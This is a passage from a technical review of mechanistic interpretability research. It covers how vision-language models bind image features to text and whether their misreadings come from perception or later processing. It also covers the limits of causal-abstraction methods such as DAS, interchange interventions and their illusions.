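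The studies seem to disagree about how long the image tokens matter, probably largely because they ask different questions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping strips worked up to about layer 24 of 28, while in the mirror experiment the image tokens lost their influence halfway through the network. To decide between "left" and "right", a model needs only the two locations, which the words already hold. To name the colour of a neighbouring square, it has to work out the square's location and then go back to the image tokens for the colour.

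Two other studies found labels that connect images with text. Saravanan and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* that VLMs give a shared binding ID to the image tokens of a 3D object and the words that refer to it. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) examined why drawing partitions and symbols onto an image helps. They found that these additions lead the model to form labels that tie each object to its partition, in both the image and the text. Their interventions indicate that the model uses these labels, so a VLM's labels can depend on visible markings as well as on location.

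### Where binding goes wrong

VLMs make more binding errors when objects share features, as in an image of a red square, a red circle and a blue square. In the 2025 study, Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs were weaker in such images than in images of more distinct objects, both for the objects described in the caption and for the one it left out.

They then tried to repair the errors. For each image with shared features, they replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with the average state from images of distinct objects in which the missing object was in the same place. The table shows accuracy on the caption task.

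| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This shows that a clear position ID helps, but the replacement also gives the model the correct position, which would help with almost any error made before that layer. The other half of the loss remained, either because the average state is an imperfect substitute or because something also goes wrong when the model retrieves the features.

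Using photographs, Kang and colleagues also found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gave wrong answers, the locations stored at the object words tended to be wrong too. This is a correlation, but it suggests that many errors arise before the model starts to compare locations.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) suggest why models do worse when objects share features. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a target, such as a green T, among 50 objects. Among the other objects, the model attended mainly to those that shared the target's colour or shape. If a model locates objects by matching features, every green letter and every T will partly match, so the position it computes may blend several locations. That would explain the weak position IDs in the earlier study, although neither study tested the whole chain from attention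 to position to answer.

People deal with crowded scenes by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do something similar. Before answering, it pointed to each object by writing down its coordinates, shape and colour. They trained another copy to answer directly. Both were almost perfect on images with one target, like those in training. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing model remained accurate. It also paid much less attention to the distractors. The researchers infer that the direct model had learned a statistical shortcut. Pointing also helped with counting, and giving the direct model a longer prompt in those tests did not close the gap.

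In Molmo-7B, a VLM trained to point, the researchers swapped attention patterns between steps of the list. When they replaced the pattern for an early object with that for a later one, Molmo wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they replaced the pattern for a later object with that for an earlier one, Molmo went on to the later object and those after it instead of counting again from the earlier one. Molmo must therefore keep some record of its progress in addition to its current focus of attention. A small group of heads in layer 19 had most of the effect on the coordinates, and similar heads exist in Qwen2.5-VL.

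## When a model misreads an image, does it fail to see or fail to use what it sees?

Suppose someone edits a photograph so that an ostrich has three legs, and a vision-language model still counts two. The vision encoder may have failed to encode the third leg, or it may have encoded the leg and the language model gave the usual answer anyway. A better encoder would help only in the first case. To tell these cases apart, researchers intervene at different points between the encoder and the answer.

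### The same question as text and as image

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares image questions with text questions that have the same content. In the counting task, the text version lists words such as "book tree book cup", and the image version shows the objects. The other tasks are solving a typed or pictured calculation, naming the colour of an object given its place in a row, recalling a fact about a named or photographed person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene from a caption or a picture. The table gives accuracy on text, then on images.

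| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Facts | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

Text was easier in all but two cases, both in Pixtral. The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each version, a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on it. They estimated how much the answer would change if each component took its value from a prompt with a different answer, and kept the components with the largest effects. They accepted a circuit if it preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer while everything outside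 it took its values from the other prompt.

The text and image circuits shared few components. Their overlap averaged 18 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes and 100 per cent is a perfect match. They had almost no overlap at the image or list tokens. The overlap was 12 per cent at the tokens of the question, which has nearly the same wording in both versions, and 38 per cent at the last token.

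Different components can still do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the components at the question's tokens between an image circuit and the text circuit, both circuits worked nearly as well as before. The same was true for the components at the last token. But when the researchers swapped the components that process the image or list itself, the circuits did no better than with randomly chosen components.

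They conclude that the gap in accuracy comes mainly from this early processing. The exchange alone doesn't establish that, because a model that read both images and lists perfectly might also use different components for each. They test the idea more directly in their next experiment.

### Image states that become useful too late

As image tokens pass through the language model, their states become more similar to those of the matching text. Much of this change happens only after the question's tokens have taken in information from the image. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used back-patching, which records the image tokens' states in later layers during one run and writes them into earlier layers during a second. For counting in Gemma, the best version copied states from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

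Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral on mood, and the other fourteen combinations of model and task gained about 3.7 points on average. The smallest gain was 0.3 points, for Qwen on facts. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

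These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. A second run also gives the model more computation, which might itself improve accuracy. To check this, they applied back-patching to the text prompts, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79 per cent of cases. Repeating the back-patching usually reduced accuracy, which also suggests that extra computation isn't the main cause of the gain.

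The later states contain only information that the model had already extracted from the image, so some of its errors arise because that information takes a usable form too late, not because the encoder missed it. For facts, this explanation has little support, because back-patching text prompts often helped Qwen and Gemma as much or more.

### Reading dots in a chart

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, asked 3,968 questions about simple scatter plots. Each plot has 1 to 16 dots at whole-number coordinates, each with its own combination of shape and colour. The model has to count the dots, give a dot's coordinates, find the distance between two dots, pick out the highest or lowest value, or calculate the mean position. LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B answered between 55 and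 69 per cent of the questions correctly. All three always counted one dot correctly but never counted 16 correctly.

The researchers first swapped image tokens between two plots, one layer of the vision encoder at a time. At the very start, swapping the tokens that contain the dots always made the model give the answer for the plot the tokens came from. This necessarily happens because swapping those tokens so early amounts to replacing the relevant parts of the picture. In deeper layers, swapping the dots' tokens had less effect, and swapping either those tokens or the remaining ones alone worked less well than swapping all of them. The encoder evidently spreads information about a dot beyond the tokens that contain it, as other researchers found with coloured squares.

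These swaps show where the information is but not where errors begin, so Tartaglini and colleagues also used probes to read the dots' coordinates from the vision encoder. The probes were 100 per cent accurate in all three models, even for combinations of coordinates absent from the probes' training data. Yet when the researchers asked the models for the coordinates of every dot, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on crowded ones, and LLaVA's fell from a peak of 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Both models did much better on most tasks when the prompt included the true coordinates.

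When given the true coordinates, the model doesn't have to read them from the image, so the improvement suggests that many errors arise before it starts its arithmetic. The probes suggest that these errors don't originate in the encoder. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore locate the problem where the encoder passes information to the language model. In LLaVA, probe accuracy drops sharply at the start of the language model and doesn't recover. In LLaMA, it rises through the language model's layers but never reaches the encoder's level. This is reasonable evidence that the transfer is faulty, although the language model may also store coordinates in a form that linear probes can't read.

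InternVL3 fits this account less well. It listed coordinates almost perfectly even on crowded plots, and giving it the true coordinates made little difference. Its remaining errors must therefore arise mostly at a later step.

The explanation also doesn't cover every question about a chart. The researchers asked about overall patterns in plots with 16 to 128 dots, such as whether two variables were correlated or which cluster a point belonged to. Giving the models the true coordinates made all three worse at these questions. Overall patterns may be harder to find in a long list of numbers than in a plot.

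Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the architecture of VLMs limits them, because fine-tuning on 100,000 examples did not make the models perfectly accurate. But fine-tuned InternVL3 counted correctly on every plot and averaged 93.7 per cent on the five basic tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 95.4 per cent without fine-tuning, so at least one VLM in 2025 could already read these plots well.

### Counting in altered images

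A model has more reason to expect a particular answer about a picture of an ostrich than about a scatter plot. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images, each containing a normal image and a version edited to change the correct count, for example by adding a leg to an animal or changing the number of pieces on a chessboard. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal image correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited image.

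The true count could often be decoded from the last token with probes. When the model wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50 per cent in 49.8 per cent of cases, or 62.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The remaining cases show no such sign that the model had registered the change.

Zhou and colleagues then ran the 3-billion-parameter model on each normal image and replaced the last token's state with the one from the altered image, at each of the 36 layers in turn. So few answers changed between the two images that counting changed answers would have revealed little. They measured a margin instead:

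margin = raw score for the altered count − raw score for the familiar count

Swaps in the early and middle layers hardly changed the margin. Swapping after layer 26 raised it by 0.067 on average, after layer 27 by 0.223, and after the last layer by 0.301. Further swaps within layer 27 showed that the jump there came from its attention step.

The model's answer depends only on the last token's state after the final layer, so swapping that state reproduces the model's full response to the altered image. The whole edit therefore moved the margin by only 0.301, making the altered count about 35 per cent more likely relative to the familiar one. About three quarters of this effect is present at the last token after layer 27.

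Zhou and colleagues infer that visual evidence influences the answer only in late layers. The swaps show this for the last token, but not for the image tokens. If a researcher swaps only the last token at layer 10, the image tokens still come from the image of the normal ostrich, and later layers can read "two" from them again.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues showed ten VLMs pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour. In nine of them, they replaced internal states from the blue-banana run with those from a run on a normal picture, at a layer chosen separately for each model.

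| States replaced | Answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

The contrast between image and text tokens shows that at these layers the image tokens still carry nearly all the colour information that the model will use. The last row adds little to this, because once every state at a layer comes from the normal picture, the remaining layers produce the same output as they would for that picture.

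Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared how strongly the models' states distinguished altered pictures from normal ones. The difference was about as large when a model wrongly gave the usual colour as when it gave the visible one. This supports their view that the models see the visible colour but the usual one then overrides it. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about counts, but with causal evidence from only one model. In two others, they found that changes in the probes' readings predicted changes in the output mainly in late layers. Some relation is unavoidable near the end of the network, because the output there depends directly on the state that the probe reads.

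### Arrows in diagrams

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. The model was 95.5 per cent accurate at naming a node's colour and 81.2 per cent accurate at recognising whether two nodes were joined. But it was only 53.9 per cent accurate at identifying an arrow's direction and 55.9 per cent accurate at judging whether a two-step path existed, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

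The researchers trained linear probes on individual tokens throughout the model. Their first probes for the colour of node A reached perfect accuracy on some patches by detecting whatever colour was there, without identifying node A. The researchers then added diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "none".

With this correction, probes could read a node's properties near the node and counts from almost anywhere, including the blank background. Probes for arrows and paths did much worse. They stayed near chance in the vision encoder, and the probes for two-step paths were only slightly above chance at the question's tokens. Yoshida and colleagues describe this as a gap between internal signals and answers. For paths the gap is small, because the probes and the model are both only slightly better than chance.

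Weak probe results don't show that the encoder failed to represent the arrows either. Probes for an arrow's colour also stayed near chance in the encoder, yet the model named that colour correctly 80.6 per cent of the time. The colour information must have been in the encoder, perhaps spread over several patches, where a probe that reads one patch at a time would miss it.

To test whether the model uses the information the probes decode, the researchers replaced the states at every position where a probe beat chance with a single average over all diagrams and positions. As a control, they overwrote the same number of random positions. In the last encoder layer they tested, overwriting the probes' positions lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than the control for node shape and 32.9 points more for arrow colour.

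For arrow direction, the extra change was at most two points at each of the six layers tested. Yoshida and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the model uses the signal, since its answers were already near chance and could hardly get worse. They had the same problem when they repeated the experiment on flowcharts, where the model was exactly at chance for both direction and paths.

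### Swapping a state or overwriting it with an average

Overwriting a state with an average removes information, while a swap replaces it with different information. Suppose node A is a red circle. Overwriting its patches removes its colour, shape and letter together. If the model then names the wrong colour, it needed something at those patches, but not necessarily the colour, because it might have failed to find node A. Overwriting random positions is only a partial control, because many of them fall on blank background.

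A swap allows a more specific prediction. If the source diagram is identical except that node A is blue, the answer should change from "red" to "blue". General damage to the network is unlikely to produce that particular answer. An average over all positions may also be unlike anything the network normally produces.

Averaging is easier to apply because it doesn't need matched pairs, and it can show that a model depends on a group of positions. But if accuracy is the only measure, averaging can't reveal unused or barely used information in a model that already answers at chance. A swap can reveal it if researchers measure scores, as with the ostrich. For arrows, researchers could swap in the patches from a diagram with the arrow reversed and see whether the scores for the two directions change.

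*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another option, which is to add enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restore one component at a time to its original value. If the right answer becomes more likely, that component passes on useful visual information. Like averaging, this method doesn't identify what that information is.

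A swap is informative only if the source would lead to a different answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains an object. In 68 to 91 per cent of the errors made by three vision-language models, applying the model's output step to a middle layer gave the right answer. Zhang then swapped in states from questions the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen, and at most one of 50 in InternVL3 at any one location. Zhang concludes that the middle-layer signal doesn't affect the answer.

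However, the correct answer for each source was the opposite of the correct answer for the base. If the model wrongly answers "no" to the base, the correct answer to the source is also "no", and the model answered the source correctly. A state that carried the source's answer would therefore leave the base's "no" unchanged, as happened here. The result is compatible with a signal that strongly affects the answer.

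### Do the studies agree?

Most of these studies find that the vision encoder captures simple visible features, such as a dot's coordinates or the colour of a banana. They locate the failure at different later points, partly because the tasks differ. Reading a crowded chart requires turning many exact positions into text, and two of the three models seem to lose accuracy as the coordinates enter the language model. With a blue banana or a three-legged ostrich, the model often gives the familiar answer even when the visual evidence is present.

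The evidence doesn't yet show whether models that misread arrows and paths fail to see them or fail to use what they see. A model may also have the parts of an answer without combining them. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that probes could read components of a solution more easily than they could predict whether the model's overall answer would be right.

The point of failure can differ between models on the same task, as it does between InternVL3 and the other two models on charts. It may also differ among one model's errors. In about half of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors on altered images, the probes found the true count, which suggests the model failed to use it. In the other half, the model may not have seen the change.

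## What does a high score prove?

An IIA of 100 per cent means that, after every swap, the network gave the answer that the causal model predicted. The score may partly reflect the search for an alignment, which adjusted the alignment until the swaps worked, although researchers usually conclude that the network follows the causal model's procedure. Several papers since 2023 have shown how a swap can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works.

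### A map that does the work itself

DAS allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any causal model that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
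- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The addition task shows why the result holds. Suppose a network adds three digits and has a different internal state for each of the 1,000 inputs. The causal model computes S1 = x + y and then adds z. We can give each input its own code number and have the map turn the state for that input into coordinates that each contain the code. With two coordinates, if (1, 2, 3) has the code 17 and (4, 5, 7) has the code 42, the map turns the first input's state into (17, 17) and the second's into (42, 42).

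Suppose S1 is aligned with the first coordinate. Swapping it from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives (42, 17), which no input produces. The map has to turn these coordinates back into a state of the network, and whoever designs the map can choose any state that ordinary runs don't use. The causal model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the designer chooses a state from which the network answers 12. For any source s and a different base b, the rule is

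(code of s, code of b) → an unused state from which the network answers C(b; S1 ← s)

There is always another unused state available, because a small enough change to a state leaves the answer the same. A table with 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs, therefore gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent. This score does not require the network to compute x + y, because the designer did the additions when filling in the table.

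The same network also fits a causal model that adds y and z first. For the pair above, that model predicts 1 + 12 = 13, so the designer only has to change the entry. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer to cover causal models with many variables.

### High scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared rotations with a much more flexible map, a reversible neural network, and measured IIA on new pairs of inputs.

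With rotations, they found the original pattern, in which IIA for the causal models that compare objects was high in the first layer and much lower in the third. When they used the reversible network instead, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The original study's evidence about where the network represents equality therefore depends on looking only for variables stored along straight directions. The most flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

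One causal model, whose variable records which object w is rather than whether w matches x, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small to learn the required map. It scored over 99 per cent on its training pairs when there were 1,000, but no more than 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million.

The hidden states probably still contained the information about w, because a check of 1.28 million of them found no two identical. But some were very close together. In the first layer, the smallest distance was about 0.0006 between states with the same two comparison results and 0.011 between states with different results. The second distance was about 19 times the first, compared with 2 times in the raw inputs. The trained network had squeezed together inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, so even a powerful map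 had trouble separating them.

The researchers also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, where a model must name the person who receives something. The causal model has one variable, recording whether the first or the second person named is the giver. Only the two largest of the four model sizes, which range from 31 to 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet IIA with the reversible network was perfect for untrained models of every size.

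The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect IIA before and throughout training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. When the researchers fitted a map to the smallest untrained model, the loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then fell suddenly. Networks sometimes learn difficult tasks this way, which suggests that the map was learning the task itself.

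An untrained network still fails on unaltered prompts, because applying the map to a state and then inverting it leaves the state unchanged. The network gives correct answers only in the runs with swaps. An IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning that the map may be supplying something the network lacks. Alpaca's best IIA on the price task is only slightly above its accuracy, so it is a much milder case.

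### Which maps to trust

The simplest response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose procedure they knew, using a task with six objects, a to f. The answer is "true" if a = b and c = d, or if c = d and e = f. An equivalent rule requires c = d and either a = b or e = f. They used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first rule and another follow the second.

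With rotations, the right causal model scored about 100 per cent in each network, while the wrong one scored about 75 per cent in the first and 65 per cent in the second. With a more flexible map, a reversible network, these differences almost disappeared. The scores therefore distinguished the two procedures only with rotations. However, the training had put each variable in its own neurons, which suits rotations particularly well.

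A network that learns without such guidance might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. A low score with rotations would then be misleading, but allowing more flexible maps makes high scores less meaningful. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. The dilemma may matter less for language models, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable non-linearly when they wrote *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

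Another response is to test the map on inputs that differ more from those used to fit it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names used in fitting. When the researchers used different names for fitting and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave perfect IIA, and rotations did reasonably well.

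One would expect this if the map for the untrained model worked like a lookup table, because a table has no entries for unfamiliar names. But testing on new inputs is not always enough. The equality experiment used new random objects in every test, and flexible maps still scored over 80 per cent on the untrained network.

Researchers should run the same search on an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, it is no evidence of what the trained network learned. They should also report results for several maps of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the simpler reversible networks used as maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only later in training, so the variable became easier to isolate as the model learned the task. However, researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They had the same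 problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of reading it from the network, and they never settled it.

The theorem matters most for the non-linear extensions of DAS in the 2025 benchmark competition. Their high scores for cities' countries and continents need these extra checks. The theorem matters less for the Alpaca study, which used rotations and found that a randomly initialised network scored barely better than chance. It doesn't affect studies that swapped whole vectors, such as the 2021 work on BERT and much of the work on binding, because they used no learned map.

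### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend a broad definition of what it means to implement a procedure. They compare the theorem to an older problem in philosophy, raised by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Both argued that if almost any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, an ordinary object can count as running almost any program. Later philosophers tried to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to respect causes and effects. The new theorem shows that this requirement is not enough for neural networks if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

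They argue that even a strange map gives a researcher control over the network, because it specifies how to change the internal state so that the output changes as the causal model predicts. This control is a real achievement on the view that a causal explanation describes what would happen under different interventions, but they distinguish it from a good explanation.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit for hierarchical equality. The variable D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. The circuit never compares the second pair separately, but D1 and D2 are equal exactly when that pair matches, so a suitable map can construct the missing comparison from them. By the broad definition, the circuit implements the procedure that compares each pair and combines the results. However, changing only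 the first pair's result requires replacing the rule that computes D2 as well as setting D1.

Many people would say this circuit doesn't really follow the two-comparison procedure. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about what makes a good explanation. Researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and they want to predict what it will do with other inputs or after further training. Tasks are also open-ended. If a child compares shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, we would expect the child to cope with up and down arrows too. A map that depends on details of the original inputs gives no reason to expect the same of the network.

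Their defence relies partly on the strange maps being hard to find, and they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true only of the causal model that stores the identity of w. Reversible networks did learn maps for the other causal models, including in untrained networks. The defence therefore depends mainly on generalisation, and they concede that a high IIA on one set of inputs may show control without providing a good explanation.

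### Swaps that open an unused path

Restricting maps to rotations does not remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a single direction can change a network's answer through a path that the network does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input, x. It has three hidden neurons:

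h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 × h2 + h3

The input reaches the output through h3. Makelov and colleagues call the h1 direction disconnected because it does not affect the output, and h2 dormant because it can affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs.

Suppose the base is 2 and the source is 10. The states are (2, 0, 2) and (10, 0, 10). Swapping h3 gives an output of 10, as it should. Swapping h1, h2 or both leaves the output at 2. But a rotation can pick out the diagonal direction between h1 and h2. Swapping along it takes h1 + h2 from the source and keeps h1 − h2 from the base. The sum is now 10 and the difference is still 2, so h1 becomes 6 and h2 becomes 4. The output is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10.

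The swap therefore works perfectly for every pair of inputs, although it never changes h3. The disconnected neuron supplies the information about the source, and the dormant neuron passes it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Earlier work found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output information about which of the two names is repeated, and that heads in later layers use it to predict the other name. The layer-8 multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 3,072 neurons, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

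The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent, the average preference disappears, and above that it reverses.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The direction DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 14% | 128% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 14% |

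For the residual stream, the third row uses only the part read by the three main heads that choose the name. Removing the rest barely changes the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP. Swapping the entire MLP state even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The same pattern appears in the small network, where swapping the diagonal works but swapping h1 and h2 together does nothing.

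The MLP's shape makes such directions easy to find. Its 3,072 neurons feed into 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its state have no effect on its output. Some of those dimensions will vary with the order of the names, because that information is in the MLP's input. Gradient descent can combine them with other directions that influence the later heads. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

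The researchers tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, and still this didn't expose the problem. IIA would have exposed it here, because the MLP swap changed the answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream. But in a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, similar directions in MLPs did change the answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part.

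### Is the result an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the proposed definition of an illusion would also include some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Sutter and colleagues add that the dispute depends partly on the definition of causality.

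The three-neuron network shows why the definition is hard to apply. One can describe its state using the diagonal direction and two others at right angles to it, (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1), instead of h1, h2 and h3. The first of these two has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in ordinary runs. In this description, the diagonal is the only direction that carries x to the output, as h3 was before. Nothing in the network's calculation makes one description more correct than the other, as Makelov and colleagues themselves point out.

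They argue that real transformers are different because the boundary between an MLP and the residual stream is meaningful. Making the MLP direction look like the normal path would require mixing the states of separate components. They think it is unlikely that the MLP contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, because the same reasoning would apply to nearly every MLP located between components that write and read a signal.

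This seems a good reason to distrust the MLP direction, but its strength depends on what counts as a natural part of the model. The result also doesn't show that DAS generally finds the wrong thing. The direction DAS found in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to one that the researchers had calculated separately, using the heads that read the signal. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and random directions about 0.03. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the 2024 reply and the version of Makelov's paper that appeared at a conference that year.

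Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no connection at the same token can carry the signal around the swap to later layers. The Alpaca study and the main benchmark comparisons searched there. This may offer less protection at earlier tokens, because attention can carry information past the swap through other tokens. The objection is therefore more relevant to the location in Alpaca shortly after the price than to the one at the end of the prompt. Studies that swapped the whole outputs of attention heads, as in much of the vision-language work, avoid this problem because they did not search for a direction.

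### Several causal models for one network

Even when an alignment uses the network's normal path, another causal model may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined small networks that compute logical functions, for which they could list every possible explanation. They found that several causal models could fit the same network and that one causal model could fit different parts of it.

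This can happen with rotations alone. For example, a network could store x, y and z in three neurons and add them in a single step. One causal model adds x and y first, another y and z, and a third x and z. The table uses (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 7, 9) as the source. Each swap replaces the sum of two neurons and keeps the difference between them.

| Partial sum swapped | Predicted answer | Network's state after the swap | Network's answer |
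|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 11 + 3 = 14 | (5, 6, 3) | 14 |
| y + z | 1 + 16 = 17 | (1, 7.5, 8.5) | 17 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 | (5.5, 2, 7.5) | 15 |

All three causal models have an IIA of 100 per cent on every pair of inputs, even though the network doesn't compute any partial sum before the final step. Additional tests can reveal this. For example, swapping only the first neuron replaces x and leaves y in place, so the layer hasn't yet combined them. This swap would be impossible if the layer held only x + y and z.

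Two causal models can both fit a network well without conflicting. In the equality experiment, the two models that fit the first layer are compatible because one is a less detailed version of the other, and the same is true of the two models that check bounds in Alpaca. Well-fitting models conflict when they imply different things about the order of steps or what the network stores.

A higher score doesn't always identify the better explanation. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that judges whether two objects are the same, but treats one particular pair of different objects as if they were the same. A causal model that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, so it would score higher than the general rule "check whether the objects match". But the general rule may work better for new objects, and it lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

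Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several may be acceptable if the aim is to predict and control a network, but researchers who want to discover the steps it takes need stricter criteria, or at least swaps for which the rival causal models predict different answers. The Alpaca study compared four procedures, and the work on lists of fruits and boxes distinguished three ways of finding an answer. The BERT study of natural logic is more open to rival explanations because it tested the relations in one tree without comparing rival procedures in the same way.

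### Internal states that no input produces

An interchange intervention copies a value from one real run of the network into another, but the resulting state may be one that no input produces. Grant and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often create such states. They distinguished harmless cases, in which the unusual part of the state has no effect on behaviour, from harmful ones, in which it activates paths that are normally inactive.

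Interventions on the three-neuron network that returns its input can produce both harmless and harmful unusual states. In ordinary runs, h1 always equals h3, and h2 is always 0. Swapping h3 from an input of 10 into an input of 2 gives (2, 0, 10). No input produces this state, but the mismatch is harmless because the output ignores h1. Swapping along the diagonal gives (6, 4, 2), which is harmful because the output then depends on h2, which is 0 in every ordinary run. An unusual state is therefore a reason for further checks, but it doesn't prove that an intervention has failed.

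GPT-2 small shows signs of the harmful kind. Normally, reversing the order of the names only slightly changes the MLP's output along the direction that affects the heads that determine the answer. After the swap found by DAS, the difference is large and has the opposite sign. The lookup table for the addition task is an extreme case, because it gets its perfect score by sending every swapped state to a place that ordinary runs never reach.

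Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search for an alignment. It pulls each swapped state towards states that the network produces naturally when the variables have the intended values:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × distance from the natural states

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. In the small network for logical conjunction, for example, the penalty would discourage swapping the first neuron alone and favour the correct rotation, which exactly reproduces the real state for two true inputs. Grant and colleagues report that their method keeps swapped states closer to natural ones while keeping the interventions useful.

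The penalty can't guarantee that a swap is harmless, because even a small departure may matter if later layers are sensitive to it. It also needs natural examples of the intended combination, and some combinations may never occur in real inputs.

This objection applies most strongly to the case studies whose interventions go well beyond ordinary swaps, such as adding very long location vectors to a model's states or combining image tokens from separate pictures. In the experiments on same-different judgements, vectors made from real objects worked and purely random ones did not, which is direct evidence that a network may handle natural and unnatural states differently.

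## Do the findings carry over to other inputs, tasks and models?
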